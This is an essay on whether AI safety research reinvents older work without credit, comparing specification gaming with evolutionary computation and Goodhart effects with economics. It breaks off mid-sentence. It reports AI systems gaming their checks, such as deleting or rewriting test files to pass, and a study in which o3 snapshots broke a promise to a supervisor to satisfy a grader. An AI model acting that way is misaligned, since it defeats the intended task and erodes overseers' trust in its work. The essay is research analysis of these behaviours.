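# Does AI Safety Research Reinvent Older Work Without Citing It?

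## What the complaint says and how it can be tested

Researchers in several older fields complain that people working on AI safety rediscover results those fields published years ago, rename them and don't credit the earlier work. Jacob Andreas, who works in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), complained on Twitter in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the internal workings of a neural network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites NLP papers that used probes from 2016 onwards, so the technique was at least seven years old when Andreas posted.

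Saphra and Wiegreffe collected several such remarks. Yonatan Belinkov called a new paper on controlling language models important, but said it failed to engage with about five years of work on the same topics. Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning to watch people "rediscover" a known piece of geometry. Yoav Artzi thought a reported ability of language models was probably not new, though he granted that current models probably do it much better. Each remark was aimed at mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by the computations inside it. The term also names a research community with close ties to AI safety. Andreas's remark, as Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint it, names no paper, so nobody can check it as it stands.

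Others have made the same complaint. *Alignment Gaps*, a forum post by an Ericsson employee with a background in formal methods, extends it to research on AI debate and on human values. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who belongs to the safety community, has warned his colleagues about reinventing and renaming outside work. Journalists have also picked it up. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the complaint a larger audience but adds no evidence, because on this point it relies on the same quotes that Saphra and Wiegreffe had gathered.

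### The community under accusation

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include work on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation. They also observe that people in the field often speak and act as if AI safety meant catastrophic risks from future systems. The critics mainly have this narrower community in mind. Some of its members write about possible dangers without running experiments. Others measure what current systems can do, study how they work inside, or change how developers train them. Much of this work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend.

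The AI safety community grew up largely outside universities. Transformer traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote about the danger of machines that improve themselves. A few established academics developed the subject further. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine with the goal of making paperclips in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. But until quite recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. Saphra told Transformer that the suspicion was like what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

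Jobs came from AI companies and non-profits, and money came from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. One such donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. Much of the research first appeared on the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (here called "the forums"). A newcomer could find training, a grant and readers without ever meeting a supervisor who would have assigned the older literature. Harding and Kirk-Giannini remark that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members are expected to read, and AI safety researchers drew their own. The complaint is therefore plausible before anyone has looked at any cases. This calls for some care, because a critic who already thinks the community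 is insular may accept the complaint on little evidence.

### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings, called weights. Its input, such as a sentence turned into numbers, goes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies another simple operation and passes on the result. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called activations.

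Training sets the network's weights. The designers choose an objective, a number that scores the network's output, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. A language model's first objective is usually accuracy at predicting the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and training adjusts the weights to increase a reward, a number that depends on what happens there. A computer must be able to calculate the objective or reward, but what the designers want is often harder to calculate. Several of the disputed ideas concern the gap between the two.

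Probing uses a network's activations to test whether it registers something, such as the difference between past and present tense. A researcher runs a few thousand labelled sentences through the network and records the activations at one layer. If *h* is the list of activations for a sentence, a linear probe computes *w · h + b*, where the list of numbers *w* and the constant *b* are fitted to the labels so that a positive result means past and a negative one means present. She then tries the probe on new sentences. High accuracy means that the activations hold information about tense in an easily readable form. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same idea geometrically: activations close to a "cat" direction are a good sign that cats are involved, though they reveal very little about how the system would answer a hard question in veterinary medicine.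 The method isn't specific to safety or even to language, so people could easily arrive at it separately.

### Four accusations

"Reinvent", "rediscover" and "fail to engage" are different charges, though critics often make them together. *Alignment Gaps* suggests that authors "may simply be unaware of, or may intentionally omit" related research. Being unaware of the research is an oversight, but omitting it intentionally is close to misconduct, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

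The most serious accusation is uncredited borrowing, which means that the authors knew the older work, used it and did not cite it. A missing citation cannot prove this, because authors who had never heard of the work would not have cited it either. The critic needs evidence that the authors knew the work, such as an earlier draft that cited it, a talk or message in which an author discussed it, or a match in notation or errors that is too close to be chance.

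In independent rediscovery, researchers reach an older result on their own, without knowing about it. The critic has to show that the older result came first and that the two results are the same. This complaint doesn't question anyone's honesty, but the researchers may still be at fault if a modest search would have found the older work.

Renaming means giving a known idea a new term, so that searches no longer connect the two literatures. Showing this requires evidence that the two terms mean the same thing. If they do, swapping one for the other in the newer definition and the older theorems should leave everything true. It also requires evidence that the literatures did become disconnected, because an author can coin a term and cite the older one in the same sentence, and readers then lose little.

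Thin citation is the hardest of the four to judge. Researchers mention the older field, perhaps by pointing to a survey, but then proceed as though its findings were irrelevant to their work. Counting references won't reveal this, so a critic has to name a particular finding and explain how it would have changed the paper. When a reader questioned how much citation *Alignment Gaps* was asking for, its author set a fairly low standard: researchers should search the literature using similar keywords and, if they find something close, mention it, explain why it does not apply, or use it and show where it falls short.

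### How ordinary is rediscovery?

Sociologists of science have long regarded independent rediscovery as normal. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote of thousands of recorded cases in which scientists made the same discovery without knowing of one another. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 in 1922. People had repeatedly noticed this pattern too, and Merton's list of them includes Comte, Engels and Einstein. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that discoveries made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation".

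If that is anywhere near right, even a long list of rediscoveries does not show that AI safety researchers differ from other scientists. Showing that would require the rate of rediscovery in a comparable field, which neither *Alignment Gaps* nor Saphra and Wiegreffe provide. But some of Merton's cases repeat work by Henry Cavendish that was still unknown when he died, so nobody could have looked it up, whereas the complaint against AI safety concerns work that was in print.

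Merton also noticed that scientists react badly when told their result is "only" a rediscovery, which may partly explain why these arguments get heated.

The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer". LITFL's *Stigler’s Law of Eponymy* recounts that he credited the idea to Merton, which makes Stigler's law an example of itself. Hubble's law is another example, since Georges Lemaître derived it two years before Edwin Hubble. The name is unfair to Lemaître, but astronomers share it, so a search for it finds the whole literature. Critics accuse AI safety researchers of a kind of renaming that causes a different problem. Two communities keep using different names for the same idea, and someone who knows one name may never come across the other.

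The usual example of an avoidable rediscovery comes from diabetes research. Clinicians measure blood glucose at intervals after a patient drinks a sugar solution, and researchers often want the total area under the resulting curve. In 1994 Mary Tai published "Tai's model" for calculating this area in *Diabetes Care*. It divides the area into rectangles and triangles and adds them up. For readings of 5, 9 and 7 at 0, 30 and 60 minutes, it gives 30 × (5 + 9)/2 + 30 × (9 + 7)/2 = 450. Her method is the trapezoidal rule, which beginning calculus courses teach and Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE.

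Four letters to the journal objected, one of them titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai answered that she had worked the method out in 1981 during a session with her statistical adviser, that the concept was common sense, and that colleagues who already used it had wanted something to cite. The letters did little to stop people from using the name. Commenters on Price's (2010) post about the episode, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reported 137 citations of Tai's paper and three of the correction. Tai's paper has since been cited more than 500 times, and in 2024 *The relationship between heart rate variability and glucose clearance* still credited the calculation to "Tai's Mathematical Model".

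### Five questions for any case

Five questions separate the accusations in a case like Tai's, and they apply equally to one from AI safety.

1. **Is the older result the same, or only analogous?** For Tai one can write out both formulas and compare them. Few cases in AI safety are so clean. A reader of *Alignment Gaps* complained that parts of it were like asking a paper on human psychology why it had not cited a paper on mice. A workable test is whether somebody could have taken the older theorem or method and used it as it stood. If carrying it over would have needed substantial new work, the charge of rediscovery fails, though the authors may still owe their readers a mention.

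2. **Could the authors have found it by searching?** This depends heavily on words. Tai could have looked up "area under a curve". An idea that goes by an unfamiliar name in a distant field is much harder to find, and it looks easier in hindsight, once a critic has supplied the name. Eugene Garfield built the Science Citation Index, which lets researchers follow references from paper to paper, partly to catch unwitting duplication. But following references works only after somebody has cited across the gap.

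3. **Did the newer work cite it?** The reference list settles this, and an angry post on social media does not. It matters which version one opens, since authors can add references between a preprint and the published paper. It matters too whether later papers by the same group repaired the omission.

4. **What did missing it cost?** *Alignment Gaps* names three harms: duplicated effort, a lost chance to build on existing science, and credit withheld from those who earned it. Lost credit is a wrong to the earlier researchers even where it slows nobody down. To show that research suffered, one needs something more specific, such as a repeated experiment or a mistake that the older literature warned against. Tai's paper contains a good specimen. She checked her formula against a "true value" that came from counting squares on graph paper, and one of the letters called this validation useless.

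5. **What did the newer work add?** It might be a proof, a larger experiment, or a demonstration that an old effect appears in a new kind of system. It might also be no more than delivery. *you can be a hero with a simple idea* (2010), a blog discussion of the Tai affair, includes the thought that one can do real good by taking what is "common as dirt" in one setting and applying it in another. Tai's abstract reported that other formulas in wide use got the area wrong by a great margin. Price listed that among the sad things about the episode, but if it was true, it is also the best argument for having published the paper.

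## Specification gaming and evolutionary computation

AI safety researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where a system scores well on its stated objective but defeats that objective's purpose. If the objective is a reward, they usually call it reward hacking. Their standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 post about a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who use simulated evolution to produce programs and designs, had encountered the same problem more than twenty years earlier.

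An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidate solutions. It scores each one with a fitness function, copies the best scorers with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats this for many generations. The fitness function plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning, and it can fail to capture what the researcher wants in the same way.

### Falling creatures and an accidental radio

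In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network driving its joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, turning their initial potential energy into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

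Closing one loophole sometimes opened another. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole improved their scores nearly tenfold by kicking off so that the head fell and the foot swung up into the air.

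Evolved software produced similar results. GenProg, an algorithm that evolves patches for faulty programs, scores each patch by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched stored target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and every other candidate received perfect scores.

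The best-known hardware case has a more interesting cause. In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, described Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency, from ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer configured each circuit on a board of programmable switches, took 20 samples of its output and calculated

fitness = *a* + *k* (*f*min / *f*max)(*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|).

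Here *a* is the amplitude of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*target the desired 25 kHz and *k* a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency approaches 1 when the output is steady. Below 60 Hz, only *a* counted. Layzell knew that scoring *a* alone would reward noise, but he included it because transistors almost never start oscillating by chance, and the search would have had nothing to select without some credit for producing a signal.

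Ten of his 20 runs gave working oscillators. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, and those signals happened to hold steady for the two milliseconds of sampling. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. Bird and Layzell were pleased, because they were studying how evolution builds new senses. They counted the radio as only the second device to have constructed its own sensor in a way comparable to nature's.

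### Why so few of the stories were in print

Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases by writing to digital-evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and kept 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author. Until then, most of the stories had circulated by word of mouth, in research groups and as comic relief in talks.

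"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" gives three reasons why researchers rarely published the surprising results of their evolution experiments. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective for a paper. The odd results were usually irrelevant to the purpose of the experiment, or ruined it. And academic papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiments. These reasons are reasonable, and they weaken the complaint against AI safety researchers, who could not have cited an anecdote from someone's talk.

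Some cases did reach print, including Bird and Layzell's, so the charge that AI safety research reinvents older work without citing it can't be dismissed entirely. In 1999 Mansanne, Schoenauer and colleagues published *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*, whose title nearly states the general lesson. They had tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological criterion as the fitness function. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that no seismologist would have accepted.

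We cannot tell from the collection how common such failures were, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from people who had answered a request for surprising ones. They suggest a survey to find out more.

### A bicycle that went in circles

Reinforcement learning also had a published precedent. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a distant goal. They used shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise wait too long for its first success. They rewarded the cyclist for approaching the goal but at first did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Like Layzell's credit for amplitude, the bonus was there to get learning started, and the learner found a way to collect it without doing the task.

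A small example shows why circling earned reward. Suppose the cyclist rides a loop through four positions, at 10, 9, 8 and 9 metres from the goal, and the naive bonus is one point for each metre the cyclist moves closer.

| Step | Distance to goal | Naive bonus | Repaired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 9 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 9 → 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 → 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 → 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 10 → 10 | +2 | 0 |

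Riding straight to the goal earns ten points of bonus, once. Six laps of the loop earn twelve, and there is always a seventh.

The repair in the last column comes from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays for a move from *s* to *s′* the bonus

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

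The factor γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. In the table, γ is 1 and the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, so the bonus for each step is how much closer the cyclist gets to the goal, and it is negative when the cyclist moves away. Over a closed loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to zero.

The same cancellation works when γ is below 1. If the reward at step *t* is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, the bonuses over *n* steps add up to γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as *n* grows, leaving −Φ(*s*₀). Every policy (a rule for choosing actions) gets this same sum from the same starting point, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

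Anyone adding a progress bonus today can use this theorem unchanged. But it preserves the optimal behavior under the original reward, even if that reward is bad. Sims's creatures were rewarded only for ground speed, so adding a potential-based bonus would have left falling over as attractive as before.

### What the safety papers cite

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues did much to interest machine-learning researchers in reward hacking with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They did not present it as their discovery. They introduce the subject partly through genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, and describe a circuit that was meant to keep time but became a radio. For this example they cite Bird and Layzell, along with Adrian Thompson, who had evolved circuits in the 1990s.

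In April 2018, a few weeks after Lehman and colleagues first posted their collection, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published *Specification Gaming Examples in AI*, a public list compiled from several earlier ones. It includes Sims's creatures, the radio and the bicycle, with their sources. In a 2020 DeepMind article, *Specification Gaming*, she and her colleagues warn that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based, and they refer the reader to Ng, Harada and Russell. Russell also founded the safety centre at Berkeley.

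*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) refers readers to the DeepMind collection for examples and connects reward hacking to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Citations also run in the other direction, so the two literatures are still connected. Lehman and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* and offer their anecdotes to AI safety researchers as further examples of how hard it is to foresee what an incentive will encourage. As of November 2026, *Habitats* (2026), a framework for letting the objectives of artificial agents evolve, listed both the shaping theorem and work on evolving environments in its references.

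### From examples to a definition

The older work consisted of cases and one theorem about bonuses. Skalse and colleagues ask more generally when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants. They call a proxy reward function and the true one hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise. The naive bicycle bonus is hackable because switching from riding home to riding in circles can raise the bonus and lower the chance of arriving.

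Their main result is that if the learner may choose among all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only in trivial cases, where one reward is constant or both rank every policy alike. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and the reward function supplies the weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist. The evolutionary anecdotes contain no equivalent result, though they suggest why someone might want to prove one.

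### Models that reason about the grader

Unlike earlier systems, modern language models have learned a good deal about how developers train models, so they can reason about the grader, the program that scores their outputs in training. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is taking unintended actions that earn high reward, from reward seeking, which is working out what would earn high reward and acting on that. People often confuse the two. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward but was not seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A model that leaves the unit tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch cheating is reward seeking, but it is not reward hacking.

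The second kind of model is hard to detect, since it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two. They wrote a large set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A matching set reversed the two preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies a coding task that can't be finished without a tool the model must promise a supervisor not to use. A model that cares about what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference in both cases, while one that seeks reward should follow the grader's.

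They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. The pattern was the same on average across 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four snapshots, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers or the law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

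As a check, they measured two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks through training by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the unmodified model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's, so this does not refute the original measurement, but it does make it risky to assume that reinforcement learning generally turns models into reward-seekers.

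### Why reward-seeking might spread in training

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training is diverse enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be. The model is based on the idea that working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment that has a grader, while a habit that works in one environment earns reward only there.

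Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research and three other organisations, have proposed a more general treatment. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that expresses in numbers the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report tests of it on several training methods and models. They want to know which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. (This concerns spread within one model's training. Cheating that passes from agent to agent is a different subject.)

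The older field had mathematics as well as anecdotes. Evolutionary biologists have used the Price equation since the 1970s to account for changes in the average value of a trait. In its simplest form, where no individual's own trait changes, the average rises by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. For a model choosing among actions, "success" is an action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose there are four equally likely actions, and training changes the probabilities of the two with the trait to 0.4 and 0.3, and of the two without it to 0.2 and 0.1. The total probability of actions with the trait rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The success ratios are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and their covariance with the trait is (1.6 + 1.2)/4 − 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the increase.

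*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to language models and takes the term "hitchhiking" from genetics. In one of its simulations, each action has a hidden quality that alone determines the reward, and a trait that tends to accompany quality. Selection for quality can then make the trait more common, even though the trait itself earns no reward. A critic comparing Trait Selection Decomposition with older work should start with the Price equation, which is much closer to it than any of the falling creatures.

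### Rediscovery or thin citation?

Plain reward hacking is the same phenomenon in the old work and the new. Redwood's models learned to pass coding tests by rewriting the test files, and one of GenProg's candidates had earlier scored well by deleting the files it was to be graded against. Lehman and colleagues' discussion of badly specified fitness functions would read almost the same with "reward" in place of "fitness". Their advice to look for ways to exploit the set-up and to watch how the highest-scoring solutions behave also applies to the new work.

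Reward-seeking has no such exact precedent, but one of the anecdotes comes close. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small self-copying programs, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in an isolated environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so a fair number passed the test. He eventually had to track copying speed along each line of descent.

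These organisms had no beliefs about Ofria or his test, so measuring what a language model believes about its grader required a new method, which Højmark and colleagues supplied. They cite nothing from evolutionary computation, and their oldest reference dates from 2016. This probably did their work little harm. Ofria's experience shows that a recognisable test may measure only behaviour under test, and they had already guarded against this by training beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt.

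Finding the older work was not especially hard. A search for "reward hacking" would not have turned up a paper about novel sensors, but Amodei and colleagues had found the evolved radio by 2016, before there was any collection of such examples to consult. The papers that established the topic therefore did not rediscover the older work without crediting it. There is some truth to the weaker criticism that later papers cite it too thinly, since they tend to credit the safety papers and leave readers to trace the earlier sources from there. Someone who read only Højmark and colleagues' reference list could easily conclude that specification gaming was first observed in the boat-racing example.

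## Goodhart effects and the economics of incentives

Optimising a proxy often weakens its link to the target. AI safety researchers call this a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, so the name is an acknowledgement of an older field. Economists noticed the effect and later worked out when a reward does harm and how strong it should be. Some safety papers build on that later work, and others never mention it.

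### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

In 1975 Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, was writing about British monetary policy. Central bankers had found statistical relationships between the money supply and other economic quantities, and they hoped to use them to guide policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

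The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently. Goodhart's law is therefore a rediscovery too, and one more instance of Stigler's law.

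The management scholar Steven Kerr made a similar point about organisations in the same year as Goodhart. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of the original article, Kerr (1995) wrote that most organisms find out what earns a reward and then do it, "or at least pretend to do" it, often to the exclusion of everything else. *Reward Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations about the article, lists examples from politics and war as well as business. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) objected that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so it can be sensible to reward one and hope for the other. Examples alone can't settle this, because working out what the same organisation would have achieved under a different reward takes a model.

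### Why a weak bonus can be best

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) addresses the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, has to get someone with different interests and private information to act on the principal's behalf. Earlier models usually gave the agent a single task, and they predicted far more performance pay than firms use. Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. They answered that most jobs consist of several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

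The model has five steps.

1. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. Call the efforts *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) and their personal cost *C*(*t*).
2. The principal gains *B*(*t*) but observes only *x* = μ(*t*) + ε, a set of signals with normally distributed errors. Some tasks may leave no signal at all.
3. The wage is α·*x* + β, where β is the fixed part and α holds the bonus rates.
4. The agent picks the efforts that maximise α·μ(*t*) − *C*(*t*).
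5. Expecting this, the principal sets the bonus rates to maximise *B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*αᵀΣα. Here *r* is the agent's dislike of risk and Σ describes the size of the errors, so the last term is the cost of letting pay depend on luck.

For their main results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent's cost of effort depends only on her total effort, not on how she divides it among tasks. A higher bonus on one task therefore makes every other task less attractive.

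Suppose a factory worker on a fixed wage works ten hours and doesn't mind how she divides them between making parts and maintaining the machine. Output is the product of the hours spent on each task. Her employer asks for an even split and gets 5 × 5 = 25. He can count parts but can't observe maintenance, and he starts paying a bonus for parts. Even a tiny bonus leads her to spend all ten hours making parts, and output falls to 10 × 0 = 0. If the bonus also persuades her to work two extra hours, output is still 12 × 0 = 0.

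A worker with some pride in the job reacts less abruptly. Suppose her discomfort from spending *h* hours on parts is *k*(*h* − 5)², and the bonus is *b* per hour. She maximises *bh* − *k*(*h* − 5)², which gives *h* = 5 + *b*/(2*k*). Output is then 25 − (*b*/(2*k*))².

| *b*/2*k* | Hours on parts | Hours on maintenance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
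| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best bonus is zero only because the factory needs both tasks. If output were the sum of the hours spent on each, ten hours would produce ten units however she split them, and a bonus that attracted extra hours would only increase output.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. They apply it to a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, a policy critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. An employer can also divide the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage, or forbid distractions instead of offering more pay to overcome them. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit several economists, including George Baker, who were reaching related results at the time.

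### When nobody is gaming the measure

A proxy can mislead even if nobody responds to it. Suppose a company tests job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true value plus independent noise. If value and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are σᵥ² and σₙ², then

E[value | proxy = *p*] = *p* · σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₙ²).

The fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting value from the proxy, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy. Because the noise is independent of value, the covariance is σᵥ², and the variance of the proxy is the sum of the variances of value and noise. If those two variances are equal, the slope is one half, so an applicant who scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is, on average, luck.

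Statisticians have known this as regression to the mean since the 1880s, when Francis Galton found that the children of very tall parents tended to be closer to average height. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described a version from decision analysis, which they called the optimizer's curse. If someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high, even if every estimate was unbiased beforehand. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists the optimizer's curse as a related entry on its page about Goodhart's law, so at least some people near the safety community have made the connection.

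Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat: "just use Bayes!" The two statements are compatible because halving every score makes the forecasts accurate on average but leaves the ranking unchanged. The company hires the same applicant and expects less of her. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

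Under these assumptions, a higher score always implies a higher expected value. That can fail when errors are rare but huge. Suppose values have variance 1, and the test is exact for 99 applicants in 100 but overstates the hundredth by ten points. An applicant who scores 3 is almost certainly worth 3, but one who scores 10 is almost certainly worth about 0, because an error is more likely than a genuine 10. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed that proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores if the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) contains a version of this result that doesn't assume the noise is independent of the goal.

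### Four variants and seven references

The regression formula predicts that results will fall short of what the measure suggested, while the multitask model predicts that rewarding the measure can make results worse. People had used Goodhart's name for both effects. To separate them, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, expanding a 2017 forum post by Garrabrant.

| Variant | What loosens the link | Example |
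|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high scores also selects for noise | The applicant who scores 3 and is worth 1.5 |
| Extremal | Selection reaches conditions in which the old relationship doesn't hold | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for |
| Causal | Acting on the measure, or on its causes, changes the relationship | Windmills that slow the wind their builders had counted on |
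| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the measure | People who bred cobras, supposedly, to collect a bounty on dead ones |

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" is open about where its idea came from. Its seven references are Goodhart, Campbell, an article on which of them came first, a book on the cobra effect, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two forum posts. The paper also acknowledges that its categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

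The charge of thin citation fits Manheim and Garrabrant's treatment of the adversarial and regressional variants. For the adversarial variant, they describe a regulator who adds a reward for some metric to an agent's existing goals, and the agent then raises the metric in a way the regulator had not considered. This is a principal–agent problem, but they cite neither Kerr nor Holmstrom and Milgrom. Their readers therefore don't learn that the regulator might do better with a weaker reward, or that the right strength depends on how well he can measure everything else he wants from the agent. For the regressional variant, they cite a forum post called "Why the tails come apart" and no statistician.

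### Measuring the damage in reward models

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for those people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against this proxy.

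Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They optimised the answers either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

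The gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. If *d* is its square root, the gold score *R* followed

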